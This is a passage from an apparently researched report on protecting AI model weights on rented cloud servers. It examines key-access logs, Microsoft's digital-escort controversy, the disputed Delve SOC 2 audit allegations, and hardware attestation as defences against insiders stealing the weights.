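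Key Access Justifications adds a reason to each request. The customer can write a policy that accepts some reasons and refuses others, such as one that lets its own servers load the weights but refuses requests from Google's support staff. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the service is available only with Assured Workloads, Google's set of packages for customers with regulatory requirements. Some packages only record the reasons. Others let the customer refuse requests, and some sovereign packages leave enforcement entirely to the outside key manager. The last arrangement protects the customer most, because otherwise Google's own key service applies the customer's policy.

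According to Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, a customer's ordinary requests carry a "modified" code for seven days after a Google administrator resets the customer's main administrative account or after emergency access to the same project. A cautious developer could treat this code as a warning and refuse the requests until it knew what had happened.

Other codes weaken the policy. REASON_UNSPECIFIED means that no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug. CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING is used when a technical fault prevents a more precise code, so it may cover support access that Google initiated. Google recommends that customers allow this code to avoid outages. A developer that follows this advice but refuses Google-initiated support may therefore still admit some of those support requests.

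### Where the key stops helping

*Protecting data with Google Cloud External Key Manager*, a Google white paper (Lance and Chuvakin, 2021), states that a provider's rogue employee "can never access encryption keys" because the provider doesn't have them. That is a fair description of a key held outside Google, but a thief would want the weights, and Google's machines still have to decrypt those.

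Google states that Key Access Justifications "only governs the transition from data-at-rest to data-in-use". Once a server has loaded the weights, it may run for weeks without requesting the key again. An operator who later found a way to read the server's memory would make no key request, so the outside log would show the server's legitimate start but not the read. Withdrawing the key would stop new servers from loading the weights but wouldn't remove them from servers already running. Google markets the combination as a way for customers to become the "ultimate arbiter of access to your data", which is accurate only while the data is stored.

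Google also supplies the reason code for each request. The outside key manager can refuse a request with a forbidden code, but it can't check whether the code is true. If altered software at Google requested the weights and cited the customer's own activity as the reason, the request would look the same as a genuine one.

An operator's decryption of the weights might still show up in the number of key requests. Suppose a developer divides its weights into 100 files, starts 200 servers a day, and sees one key request per file each time a server starts. Its key manager would log 20,000 requests a day, and an operator who decrypted one extra copy would add 100. The developer could find the extra requests by comparing the log with its own record of server starts, although repeated requests after network errors might hide the difference. An operator who copied the weights during a legitimate start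 would add no requests. A stricter key manager could release the key only to machines that prove which software they have loaded.

The developer can also check the two logs against each other. If the key manager records a request for support purposes and Access Transparency has no matching entry, the developer can ask Google about that request. The mismatch wouldn't prove concealment, because Google Cloud cautions that the reason codes in the two logs aren't equivalent and shouldn't be compared directly.

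### Microsoft's versions

Like Access Approval, Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject a support engineer's request to access their data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to its documentation, Microsoft doesn't send Lockbox requests for emergencies outside its standard procedures, for legal demands, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident while troubleshooting the platform. So a developer who received no Lockbox requests in a year would know only that nobody had asked for access through Lockbox.

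In June 2025 Microsoft announced Data Guardian, under which staff who live in Europe approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to systems that hold European customers' data. A tamper-evident ledger records this access. A developer should ask which services the arrangement now covers before relying on it. The ledger would make later changes to its records detectable, but an engineer who got in by an unmonitored route wouldn't appear in it. Unlike a log alone, live monitoring could stop a theft in progress if the person watching understands the engineer's commands well enough to recognise a harmful one.

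## Microsoft's "digital escorts" and the assessments that preceded their exposure

For about a decade, Microsoft relied on this kind of live monitoring in the cloud systems it runs for the US government. Engineers in China and other countries worked out how to fix faults, while "digital escorts" in the United States watched them and entered their commands, often without understanding them. ProPublica exposed the arrangement in July 2025, after outside assessors and government officials had approved the systems for years. The case concerns government data, and nobody has alleged a theft of model weights. But a provider that promises to restrict who can reach a developer's weights could pass an audit in the same way.

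### From ticket to command

When a Microsoft cloud product needed technical support, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work, and an escort in the United States picked up the ticket. They met on a Microsoft Teams call, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands. The escort, who was the only one of the two who needed an account on the federal system, pasted them in with little inspection.

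The staffing company Insight Global supplied Microsoft with about 50 escorts, and one of them told ProPublica that the team handled hundreds of interactions with engineers in China each month.

Microsoft devised the escort arrangement because the Defense Department doesn't let foreigners handle its sensitive data. Indy Crowley, then a senior programme manager at Microsoft, recalled that department officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft considered that too expensive, and Crowley said escorts were "the path of least resistance".

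### What an escort could catch

In January 2025 Insight Global advertised for an escort at a starting rate of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the company listed certain technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. An escort could probably stop an engineer who openly asked for a customer's file. But if a script (a file of commands that run together) called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, Erickson said, the escorts "would have no idea".

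An escort can recognise a harmful command only if they know which files it affects, where it sends them and whether the repair needs that step. Escorting resembles the two-person approval that RAND recommends for sensitive code, but a second person adds little protection if they can't judge what the first one proposes. If the systems had held model weights, a command that copied them to another server might have looked like an ordinary backup.

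Microsoft told ProPublica that its other safeguards included training for the escorts, automated code review and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a US employee checked requests. It wouldn't explain how Lockbox worked. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said that audit logs could also reveal problems and that the remaining risk was minimal. Erickson believed the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

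An escort who still worked for Insight Global was less confident. The escort said someone would "absolutely" catch an engineer who installed an update that let outsiders in, but perhaps not before the update did damage. ProPublica reported no attack through an escorted session and said it is difficult to know whether one ever happened.

### What the rules required

Companies that sell cloud services to US agencies go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, known as FedRAMP. The Defense Department adds its own requirements, which its technology agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), publishes. The version in force when Microsoft filed its 2025 security plan was DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). For sensitive unclassified data, the usual process had four steps:

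1. An accredited assessment firm tests the provider's controls against FedRAMP's baseline and the department's additions, and writes a report.
2. DISA's own assessors validate the report and judge the overall risk.
3. A DISA official decides whether to authorise the service.
4. Each part of the department that wants to use the service decides whether to accept the risk to its own data.

At this level of sensitivity, everyone with access to the systems or data had to be a US citizen, US national or other "US person", a category that includes permanent residents. DISA added that "No Foreign persons may have such access."

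Whether Microsoft broke this rule depends on what counts as access. Microsoft said its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". DISA at first struggled to find anyone who had heard of escorts, but later gave ProPublica a similar account, saying the workers only advised authorised administrators.

The guide better supports a stricter reading. DISA wrote that its main concern included provider staff whose responsibilities "can affect the security" of the technology that handles the department's information. An engineer who writes the commands for a server seems to fit that description, even if someone else pastes them in. In its personnel rules, DISA mentioned escorts only for people without electronic access, such as janitors.

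Older federal guidance on maintenance allowed escorts for workers who lacked clearance or citizenship, but it required the escorts to be "technically qualified". It was meant for on-site work, where an escort could keep a visitor from seeing any sensitive information.

### What Microsoft's plan disclosed

In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan, dated 28 February, that Microsoft had submitted to DISA. Providers describe their protections in these plans, and officials decide whether the protections are acceptable. Microsoft covered escorts in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document. It wrote that when "non-screened personnel" asked for access to its government cloud, a screened operator with access would escort them.

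Microsoft didn't mention China or foreign engineers in the plan, or disclose that the escorts might work for a staffing company. The term "non-screened personnel" could just as well have meant new employees in Seattle who were waiting for their background checks.

The reporting does not show that Microsoft's sentence was false, since unscreened people did work through screened ones. A SOC 2 auditor also starts from the company's own description, and this case illustrates how a description can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters most to the customer.

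Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement in its plans, using similar wording for years, and that the government approved it. It also says its staff and contractors worked in a manner "consistent with US Government requirements and processes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth partly supported the second claim, saying in remarks reported by ProPublica that the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

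Crowley's account also gives some support to the first claim. If he remembers correctly, officials worried about Microsoft's foreign workforce a decade ago and asked who would be "behind the curtain", so some people in government understood the issue then. Their successors had only the written description, and John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, hadn't heard of digital escorts until ProPublica contacted him.

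ProPublica also found that Microsoft used similar escorts in a cloud that served parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft said it had told FedRAMP about the escorts, but wouldn't say whether it had mentioned China.

### What the assessor was hired to do

Microsoft hired the assessment firm Kratos for its initial FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisations and for the annual assessments that followed. Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately". By that standard, the paragraphs on escorted access could pass if Kratos confirmed that unscreened people had escorts and that the escorts had been screened.

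Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not to federal officials. A demonstration shows how commands pass from one person to another, but not necessarily who usually sends them, since Microsoft could have chosen an engineer in any country to take part.

Kratos didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened personnel could include foreigners. The department needed a clearer definition of access if the assessors knew and thought the arrangement complied, or an assessor who looked at different evidence if they didn't know.

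Microsoft also paid Kratos, as FedRAMP's system requires. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with the firm said, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos vehemently denied this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent body that examines the firm's impartiality. The anonymous accusation is weak evidence about this assessment, because an honest assessor could have approved the paragraphs as Microsoft wrote them.

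### Where the engineer's country would have appeared

The Defense Department already had a rule about nationality, so a wider scope would not have helped much. The obvious test of the rule would have been to check the citizenship of everyone with an account on the government cloud. They might all have passed, because the engineers in China didn't need accounts.

Judging by how the sessions worked, much of the evidence an assessor would normally collect identified only the escort.

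| Evidence | Would it have revealed an engineer in China? |
|---|---|
| List of accounts on the government cloud | No, the escort held the account |
| Escorts' clearances and training records | No |
| Server log of commands | Probably not, since the escort entered them |
| Contract with the staffing company | Probably not, but it would have shown that escorts were contractors |
| Ticket for each session, matched to Microsoft's staff directory | Yes, if the directory gave the engineer's office |
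| Record of who joined the Teams call, and from where | Probably |

Microsoft presumably held the evidence listed in the last two rows, because it needed tickets and calls to run the service. The assessor had to start from a list of sessions and ask who had requested each one.

Even a random sample of 25 escorted sessions would probably have included one directed by an engineer in China. Engineers there directed hundreds of sessions a month, though their share of the total isn't public.

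The same gap could affect the logs customers receive. If a provider used escorts on a developer's servers and logged only the account holder's location, the developer would see a US employee connecting from the United States.

Sherman blamed the episode on "not asking the perfect question", meaning one that listed every forbidden arrangement. That seems too generous to the people who read the plan. Microsoft had written in it that unscreened people worked on the system through other people. An assessor or a DISA official needed only to ask who the unscreened people were and where they worked, then check the answer against the tickets.

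There were also public clues. Insight Global's advertisement described bringing engineers without clearances "into the secured environment" of the government's cloud. According to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, which summarises a ProPublica podcast, a researcher found Microsoft patents on digital escorts by searching the US Patent Office's site for "Microsoft" and "escort".

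### When reviewers did push

A more sceptical assessor might have uncovered Microsoft's use of digital escorts without ending it. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the escorts to a Defense Department hotline. The complaint reached DISA's inspector general, whose office interviewed him and three other people. That August the office closed the case, judging it a matter for management, and passed the information on. DISA accepted Microsoft's next security plan at least six months later.

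FedRAMP's review of another Microsoft product, a suite of office software for sensitive government data called Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), shows a different limit. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's reviewers began asking Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams of how data moved through the system and where it was encrypted. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but never got the detail they wanted. Microsoft replied that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

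According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessors hired by Microsoft, Kratos and Coalfire, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because assessors might be unwilling to criticise a paying client in an official report. It later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it believed the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with that decision and denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

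In late 2024 a new team reviewing GCC High reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised it on 26 December, largely because several agencies already depended on it, but attached conditions and a cover report on its deficiencies.

That dispute was mostly about encryption. Microsoft also used escorted engineers from China in GCC High, and a Justice Department employee said department officials learned of this from ProPublica. Microsoft concedes that the written security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Despite nearly five years of unusually persistent questions about how data moved, those officials had evidently not learned who was maintaining the system.

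### What changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first report, and later did the same for its other government systems. Amazon told ProPublica that it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Google said that its public-sector business has no digital escort programme. Those answers cover government customers, so an AI developer that rents ordinary commercial servers would have to ask whether the same is true of those servers.

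In a memorandum of 18 July 2025, Hegseth ordered a review of the technology that the Department of Defense buys, including cloud services (Department of Defense, 2025). He also told the official in charge of intelligence and security to check cloud providers' personnel practices and insider-threat programmes. In August he announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into whether its engineers in China had compromised national security, and a new third-party audit of the escort programme. The investigation was still open in March 2026, and neither its findings nor the audit's appear to be public.

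In September 2025, according to ProPublica, the department changed its rules to limit the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to. Providers also had to keep logs of the escort, the person under escort, their country of origin and the commands run. An assessor can use such a log to sample sessions according to who directed them. Because the provider writes the log, the assessor would want to compare it with the tickets and the staff directory.

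DISA revised the rules again in June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the new version, advises that escorts are acceptable for physical visits by people without electronic access, such as cleaners, but can't replace the eligibility required to work on the system remotely. Under this reading, anyone who executes commands, views protected information or provides technical support has to meet the personnel requirements. InfusionPoints tells providers to trace access through support queues, outside vendors and emergency procedures, because a list of privileged accounts won't include everyone who can influence what happens on the machines.

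## The Delve allegations and the independence of SOC 2 auditors

Microsoft's security plan left out an important fact, but nobody has shown that anything in it was false. In March 2026 an anonymous writer made the more serious accusation that Delve, a company that prepares others for SOC 2 examinations, gave customers invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed the reports without checking. Delve denies this, and the accusations remain unproven. They mostly concern small companies, not the big cloud providers, but any customer who relies on a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor did the work the report describes.

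### The leaked reports

Delve's software gives companies policies to adopt, forms to fill in and a place to upload screenshots, which an auditor can then review. In late December 2025 hundreds of its customers received an email warning that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was open to the public. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., an account called DeepDelver published a long article on 18 March 2026 based partly on those files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have investigated with people from other customers.

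DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence, about software that scans devices, in 493 of them. Counting one stock sentence doesn't measure how similar the whole reports were. Many of the files were drafts, and some were tests with "g" or "sdf" in place of a company's name. The sentence also comes from the part of the report where the company describes its own system, so the copied text may be false, but the auditor didn't write it.

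DeepDelver's more damaging finding was that the auditor's tests and results were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports. In each one, the auditor supposedly couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Each also contained the same grammatical mistake in a statement that there had been no security incidents.

If each company had a 1% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about 7%. At 5% each, that chance would be less than two in a million. Some of these companies may have had no customers to lose, and auditors could have corrected the drafts later. But if the sentence reached hundreds of final reports unchanged, it is hard to believe that an auditor checked it each time.

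DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had supplied a company description, network diagram or signature. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include conclusions written before the audit period ended and controls marked effective without evidence of access reviews. Companies use access reviews to find people who no longer need their permissions, so a false result could hide a former administrator's continued access to model weights.

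The allegedly invented records include board meeting minutes. Delve's form had several sections of the minutes already written, with blanks for the action items and the next meeting date. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted these minutes for a meeting that never took place. DeepDelver also accuses Delve of marking training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

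### What Delve disputes

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* accepts some of the facts but rejects DeepDelver's interpretation of them.

| Point | DeepDelver's account | Delve's account |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports existed before auditors tested controls | Yes | Yes, Delve gives customers a draft to edit and the auditors test controls next |
| Reports shared wording | Yes, because Delve generated them from its own template | Yes, because companies adopt standard controls and Delve uses auditors' templates |
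| Delve decided the results | Yes | No, independent licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions |
| Pre-filled minutes and forms were fake evidence | Yes | No, they were starting points that customers had to review and finish |

Standard controls could explain why hundreds of reports listed the same tests, but not why the results were identical, since those should depend on what the auditor found at each company. Delve's best answer is that the results in a draft were provisional. DeepDelver compares draft and final reports for two companies and says the only change was the audit firm's digital signature. An honest auditor might change nothing if every control had worked. But DeepDelver says their own company had no contractors, while every Type 2 report from the main audit firm described a test on a sample of new contractors.

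In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign. He had earlier blamed human error for making Delve's audit spreadsheet public, in an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both accounts could be true, since someone could have copied a file that Delve left exposed. Either way, the spreadsheet is probably genuine, because Kaushik complained that the attacker took it.

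Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard. He said the company was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering free repeat audits. Delve also promised to let customers talk directly with their auditors. These changes suggest the old process had problems, but they aren't an admission of fraud.

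The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve in April, according to the Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. This was a business decision and does not establish that the allegations are true. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but this is weak evidence that one exists. As of early October 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appears to have publicly ruled on the allegations. The blog Development Corporate reports that Accorp, the firm DeepDelver accuses of signing most of the SOC 2 reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

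### Catching false evidence

DeepDelver makes two separate allegations, that false evidence reached the auditor and that the auditor didn't act as an independent check on it.

The first can happen even if the auditor does some real work. DeepDelver thinks this happened with the software company Lovable, whose report came from the audit firm Prescient Assurance. The tests and conclusions looked specific to Lovable, but the company's description and its board minutes contained Delve's standard text. DeepDelver assumes, without proof, that Delve misled the auditor.

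An auditor could have exposed much of the alleged fabrication with ordinary steps:

| Evidence the auditor receives | A step that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of a board meeting that never happened | Ask two directors separately what they discussed, and look for the invitation |
| A screenshot of secure laptop settings, with no name or device number | Pick an employee from the payroll and watch them open the settings |
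| A completed background check | Ask the company that carried it out for its own record |
| A statement that backups run every day | Inspect the backup service's log for several dates |
| A test on new contractors at a company that has none | Ask for the full list of contractors and compare it with payments |

Each step works because it brings in a person or record that the author of the false document may not have prepared. The steps would be less effective if the whole company took part in the deception. But according to DeepDelver, customers made false claims by accepting default text, often without much thought. Such customers are unlikely to have prepared consistent answers for an interview, so even a fairly short one might have exposed the problem.

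### Catching an auditor who doesn't test

Better audit procedures won't help if an auditor signs whatever report arrives without carrying out the procedures. Someone else has to check the auditor's working papers, which record who tested what, when, and with what result. A senior colleague who reviewed them before the report was signed could notice that the conclusions predated the evidence, or that there was no evidence.

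Licensing provides a basic check on SOC 2 auditors. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may issue SOC 2 reports, and US states license them. State boards can also take action against CPAs, including over conduct that a federal agency has already punished, as NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* explains. A reader can look up a firm's licence in a few minutes, though a valid licence only shows that the firm may do the work. In one leaked draft, DeepDelver found one firm's name on the cover and another's licence number beneath the opinion, a mismatch that a reader could have caught by looking up the number.

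The AICPA requires auditors to be independent of the companies they examine, both in fact and in appearance. An auditor who lets someone else decide the test results gives up the judgement the customer relies on. *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers*, an April 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, warns about any arrangement that limits an auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

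In peer review, an accountant from another firm examines a sample of a firm's work, normally every three years. The AICPA classifies SOC 2 examinations as "must select", so the sample must include at least one if the firm performs them. The reviewer reads the working papers, which customers don't normally see.

Peer review is much better at exposing a firm that mass-produces reports than one that does a favour for a single important client. If a firm issued the same results to every client, a reviewer would need to compare only two files to see it. But if the firm did honest work for 99 clients and neglected one, a reviewer who picked three of the 100 files at random would have a 97% chance of missing the bad one. Peer review also happens after the fact, when customers may have relied on a false report for years.

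### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that commissions a SOC 2 examination chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It usually needs the report to win customers, so it has a reason to prefer an auditor who is quick, cheap and unlikely to find fault. The auditor knows that the client can hire someone else next year. The risk of being sued or of losing its licence or reputation gives the audit firm a reason to be careful, as long as it believes that someone might discover careless work.

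A software company that refers clients to auditors can make this incentive stronger. Suppose a small audit firm earns $1,000 from each of 400 reports a year, and 360 of those clients come through one software company. Refusing to sign one report may cost the firm that client's $1,000, but if the software company then stops sending clients, the firm loses $360,000 a year. The auditor can see this risk even if the software company never asks for a false opinion.

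Price also limits how much work an auditor can do. DeepDelver says a director of another audit firm offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 security certification for less than $2,000 in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on both. Software can save time by collecting records, but someone still has to judge whether those records are good evidence.

The AICPA had warned about this business before DeepDelver's article appeared. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, dated 1 February 2026, describes software companies that can't issue opinions themselves and have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. Some of their marketing refers to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year. The article also acknowledges that the companies' tools give auditors a chance to use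 modern technology, provided they maintain quality.

In May the AICPA gave its peer reviewers more specific instructions. Kindem's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical reports, samples and tests across clients make an examination "nonconforming", meaning it falls short of professional standards. According to the compliance company CertPro, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these peer reviews from 1 June. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* adds that the AICPA's measures include monitoring firms that issue large numbers of SOC 2 reports.

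This guidance targets the kind of copying that DeepDelver describes. It may be less effective against a firm that varies the wording but still doesn't test, unless reviewers read the evidence closely. Under the guidance, the audited company also still pays its auditor, an arrangement some reform proposals would change.

### What the case means for cloud providers

The Delve allegations are poor evidence about the audits of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DeepDelver doesn't accuse any of the three of using Delve, and makes no accusation against Ernst & Young, which audits AWS and Google. A firm of that size depends less on any one client than a small auditor does, and has far more to lose from a scandal. A large provider's customers also include banks and governments whose specialists read the full report each year. *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the alleged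 practices aren't the norm, but acknowledges that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

The big providers still choose and pay their auditors and produce most of the evidence. A large audit firm would be very unlikely to sign hundreds of identical reports, but it might give a valuable client the benefit of the doubt about one awkward exception. The leaked files don't show how often that happens.

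Weak reports from smaller companies could still affect the security of model weights. A cloud provider might accept a SOC 2 report from a contractor whose staff help to run its servers. A small AI developer might also have its own report, which should include a passage identifying the cloud host's controls that the developer depends on. In the leaked files, this passage was the same for companies using Amazon, Google or Microsoft, apart from the host's name.

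Mondaq suggests that readers of an audit report ask who performed the audit, whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, and whether the findings make sense. In the leaked reports, for example, the result given for the cyber insurance test was a statement about security incidents that did not mention a policy. KPMG, which sells such audits, sensibly advises readers in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) to judge the scope, the rigour of the tests and the findings.

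A carefully fabricated report would have none of these signs, and "no exceptions noted" looks the same even if the auditor tested nothing. A developer with valuable weights could ask the provider for the dates of its access reviews, the number of accounts that lost access, and permission to discuss the tests with the auditor. The answers would still come from the provider and its auditor, but the developer could check some of them against its own records.

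## Hardware attestation as evidence that staff did not write

If the Delve allegations are true, some auditors accepted evidence that people had written to suit the result. With remote attestation, the server's hardware produces the evidence by signing a report of which software it has loaded, and an outside party checks the signature. A developer can then release the key to its weights only after a satisfactory report, so a server with the wrong software can't decrypt them. This works well against an operator who has only software access, but much less well against someone who can open the server, and the cloud provider controls physical access to it.

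### Protected memory on processors and accelerators

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide the decrypted weights in a server's memory from anyone who controls its operating system or hypervisor. The processor sets aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The processor also blocks the rest of the machine from reading the area and switches off debugging features that would let someone watch the program inside. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual server.

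The protection must also cover the accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators do this together with Intel TDX. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic among the accelerators and between them and the processor. The customer checks one report from Intel's hardware and another from Nvidia's, and the accelerator releases its session keys only if the checks succeed. The weights should then stay protected wherever they are in the server.

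According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), attestation reports don't yet let a customer who rents several linked Blackwell accelerators verify the program that manages the switches between them, or its switch settings. This gap matters because developers usually spread a large model across several accelerators. Encryption on the links may limit the damage if someone tampers with the switches.

Some accelerators have no such features. For these, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a fallback in which only the processor's protected area may use the accelerator. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and the paper calls this "not airtight".

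### From startup to the decryption key

To measure software, in this context, is to calculate its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can expose changes to a log. A machine that measures its startup combines the hashes in order:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If one component changes, the result changes at that step and at every later one, and nobody knows a practical way to choose a later component that restores the expected value. The customer can calculate the expected value beforehand from the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, cites an open-source tool for this.

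In simplified form, a server obtains the key to the weights as follows:

1. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
2. The program in the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key never leaves the area.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the temporary public key and a random number chosen by the key service.
4. The key service traces the signature to the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is its own and that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with its list of approved values.
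5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The program opens the message with its private key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected area.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel's reports have a 64-byte field that customers often use for this purpose. The messages travel through software that the provider controls, so an operator can copy the message in step 5, but the temporary key prevents the operator from reading it.

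### An operator adds a login tool

Suppose a developer approves an image containing startup firmware, a minimal operating system, and a program that loads the weights. Nobody can log in to it. Its measurement begins 7f3a, and the developer's key service releases the key only for that measurement.

Suppose an operator who wants to copy the weights adds a small remote-login program to the operating system before the server starts. A customer who sent the model a prompt would notice no difference. But the hardware hashes the altered operating system, so the measurement changes and now begins with c21e.

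The operator can't edit the report, because the signature would no longer match. Sending a report from an unaltered server wouldn't work either, because the reply would be encrypted with that server's temporary public key and the altered server couldn't decrypt it. The key service doesn't find c21e on its list, so it withholds the key, and the altered server can't read the encrypted weights it holds. If the key service logs refusals, the developer also learns that something was wrong.

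Auditors might have missed this tool in a SOC 2 examination because the provider left it off its inventory. Attestation doesn't require anyone to list the tool or know it exists, because any addition to the image changes the measurement.

The operator might have more success installing the tool after the server has started. Rezabek and colleagues point out that AMD's measurement covers only the launch, whereas Intel also provides registers for recording what loads afterwards. The safest approved image allows nothing to be installed while it runs. The operator might also start an old version that the developer once approved but that has a known security flaw. Its report would still be valid, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to withdraw a retired version's access to the key.

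### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report is a statement, signed with a genuine hardware key, that a machine had loaded particular software. If nobody has stolen the signing key and the hardware measured the software correctly, the developer knows which program received the decryption key for its weights.

An auditor could check every attestation report instead of a sample of 25. If the developer starts 200 servers a day and its key service keeps every report, there will be 73,000 after a year. A program could check them all in under 20 minutes, judging by the speed that *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) gives for such checks on an Intel server. Entries are also harder to omit from this list than from a list of access grants, because a server must produce an acceptable report to receive the key.

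That reasoning assumes that the key service followed its rules and that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover backups in their paper, but they warn that insecure ones may defeat the whole arrangement. So the auditor would still have to examine the key service and look for forgotten copies.

A valid report doesn't prove that the software is harmless. If someone added the measurement of a program that sends the weights to an outsider to the approved list, the key service would release the key to that program. The report also doesn't reveal what someone has attached to the motherboard, or whether anyone is monitoring the encrypted memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data.

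### Knowing what the approved software does

Someone therefore has to establish that the software behind 7f3a can't leak the weights, and the obvious way is to read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that works with many models and contains no secrets, so the developer can share its code with the provider, or publish it, without revealing anything about the model. A short program is best, because a reviewer has to follow every path by which data could leave.

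Servers run compiled code, and whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the source. With a *reproducible build*, the same source always produces exactly the same file. The provider can build the loader and publish the file's hash, and the developer can then build the loader on its own computers. If the hashes match, the provider added nothing during compilation.

A build typically has three stages (compiling the program, packaging it with the libraries it needs, and turning the package into a startup image), and each has to be reproducible. A date stamp in one file is enough to change the hash. If both companies downloaded the same corrupted compiler, their builds would match even though both were corrupted. Still, a reproducible build together with attestation would show whether the software on the servers came from the code that the engineers described, a question that NCC left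 open about Nitro.

A later update could undo all this. A public log helps if nobody can remove entries and the key service withholds keys from any version that isn't listed.

Apple has built a system of this kind for its customers' data. Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple rules out any privileged interface that would let its staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a serious outage. It also rules out any way of widening staff access while the system runs, such as loading more software, which would stop an operator from waiting until after startup to gain access.

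Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build. According to its announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), a user's device will send data only to a server that attests to running "publicly listed software". If Apple's staff made a version that secretly recorded requests and left it out of the public log, iPhones would not send data to servers running it. If they listed it, researchers could download it, and the entry would remain as evidence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent and for running each release on an ordinary Mac. Researchers might still not examine a release, or might miss a subtle flaw in it, but the log makes a secret change much harder.

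| | Private Cloud Compute | Weights on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Users' requests | The developer's weights |
| Who checks the report | The user's device | The key service |
| Who can inspect the software | Outside researchers | The developer, and others if it publishes the code |
| Whose hardware signs the report | Apple's | Amazon's, or that of Intel, AMD or Nvidia |
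| Who runs the servers | Apple | The cloud provider |

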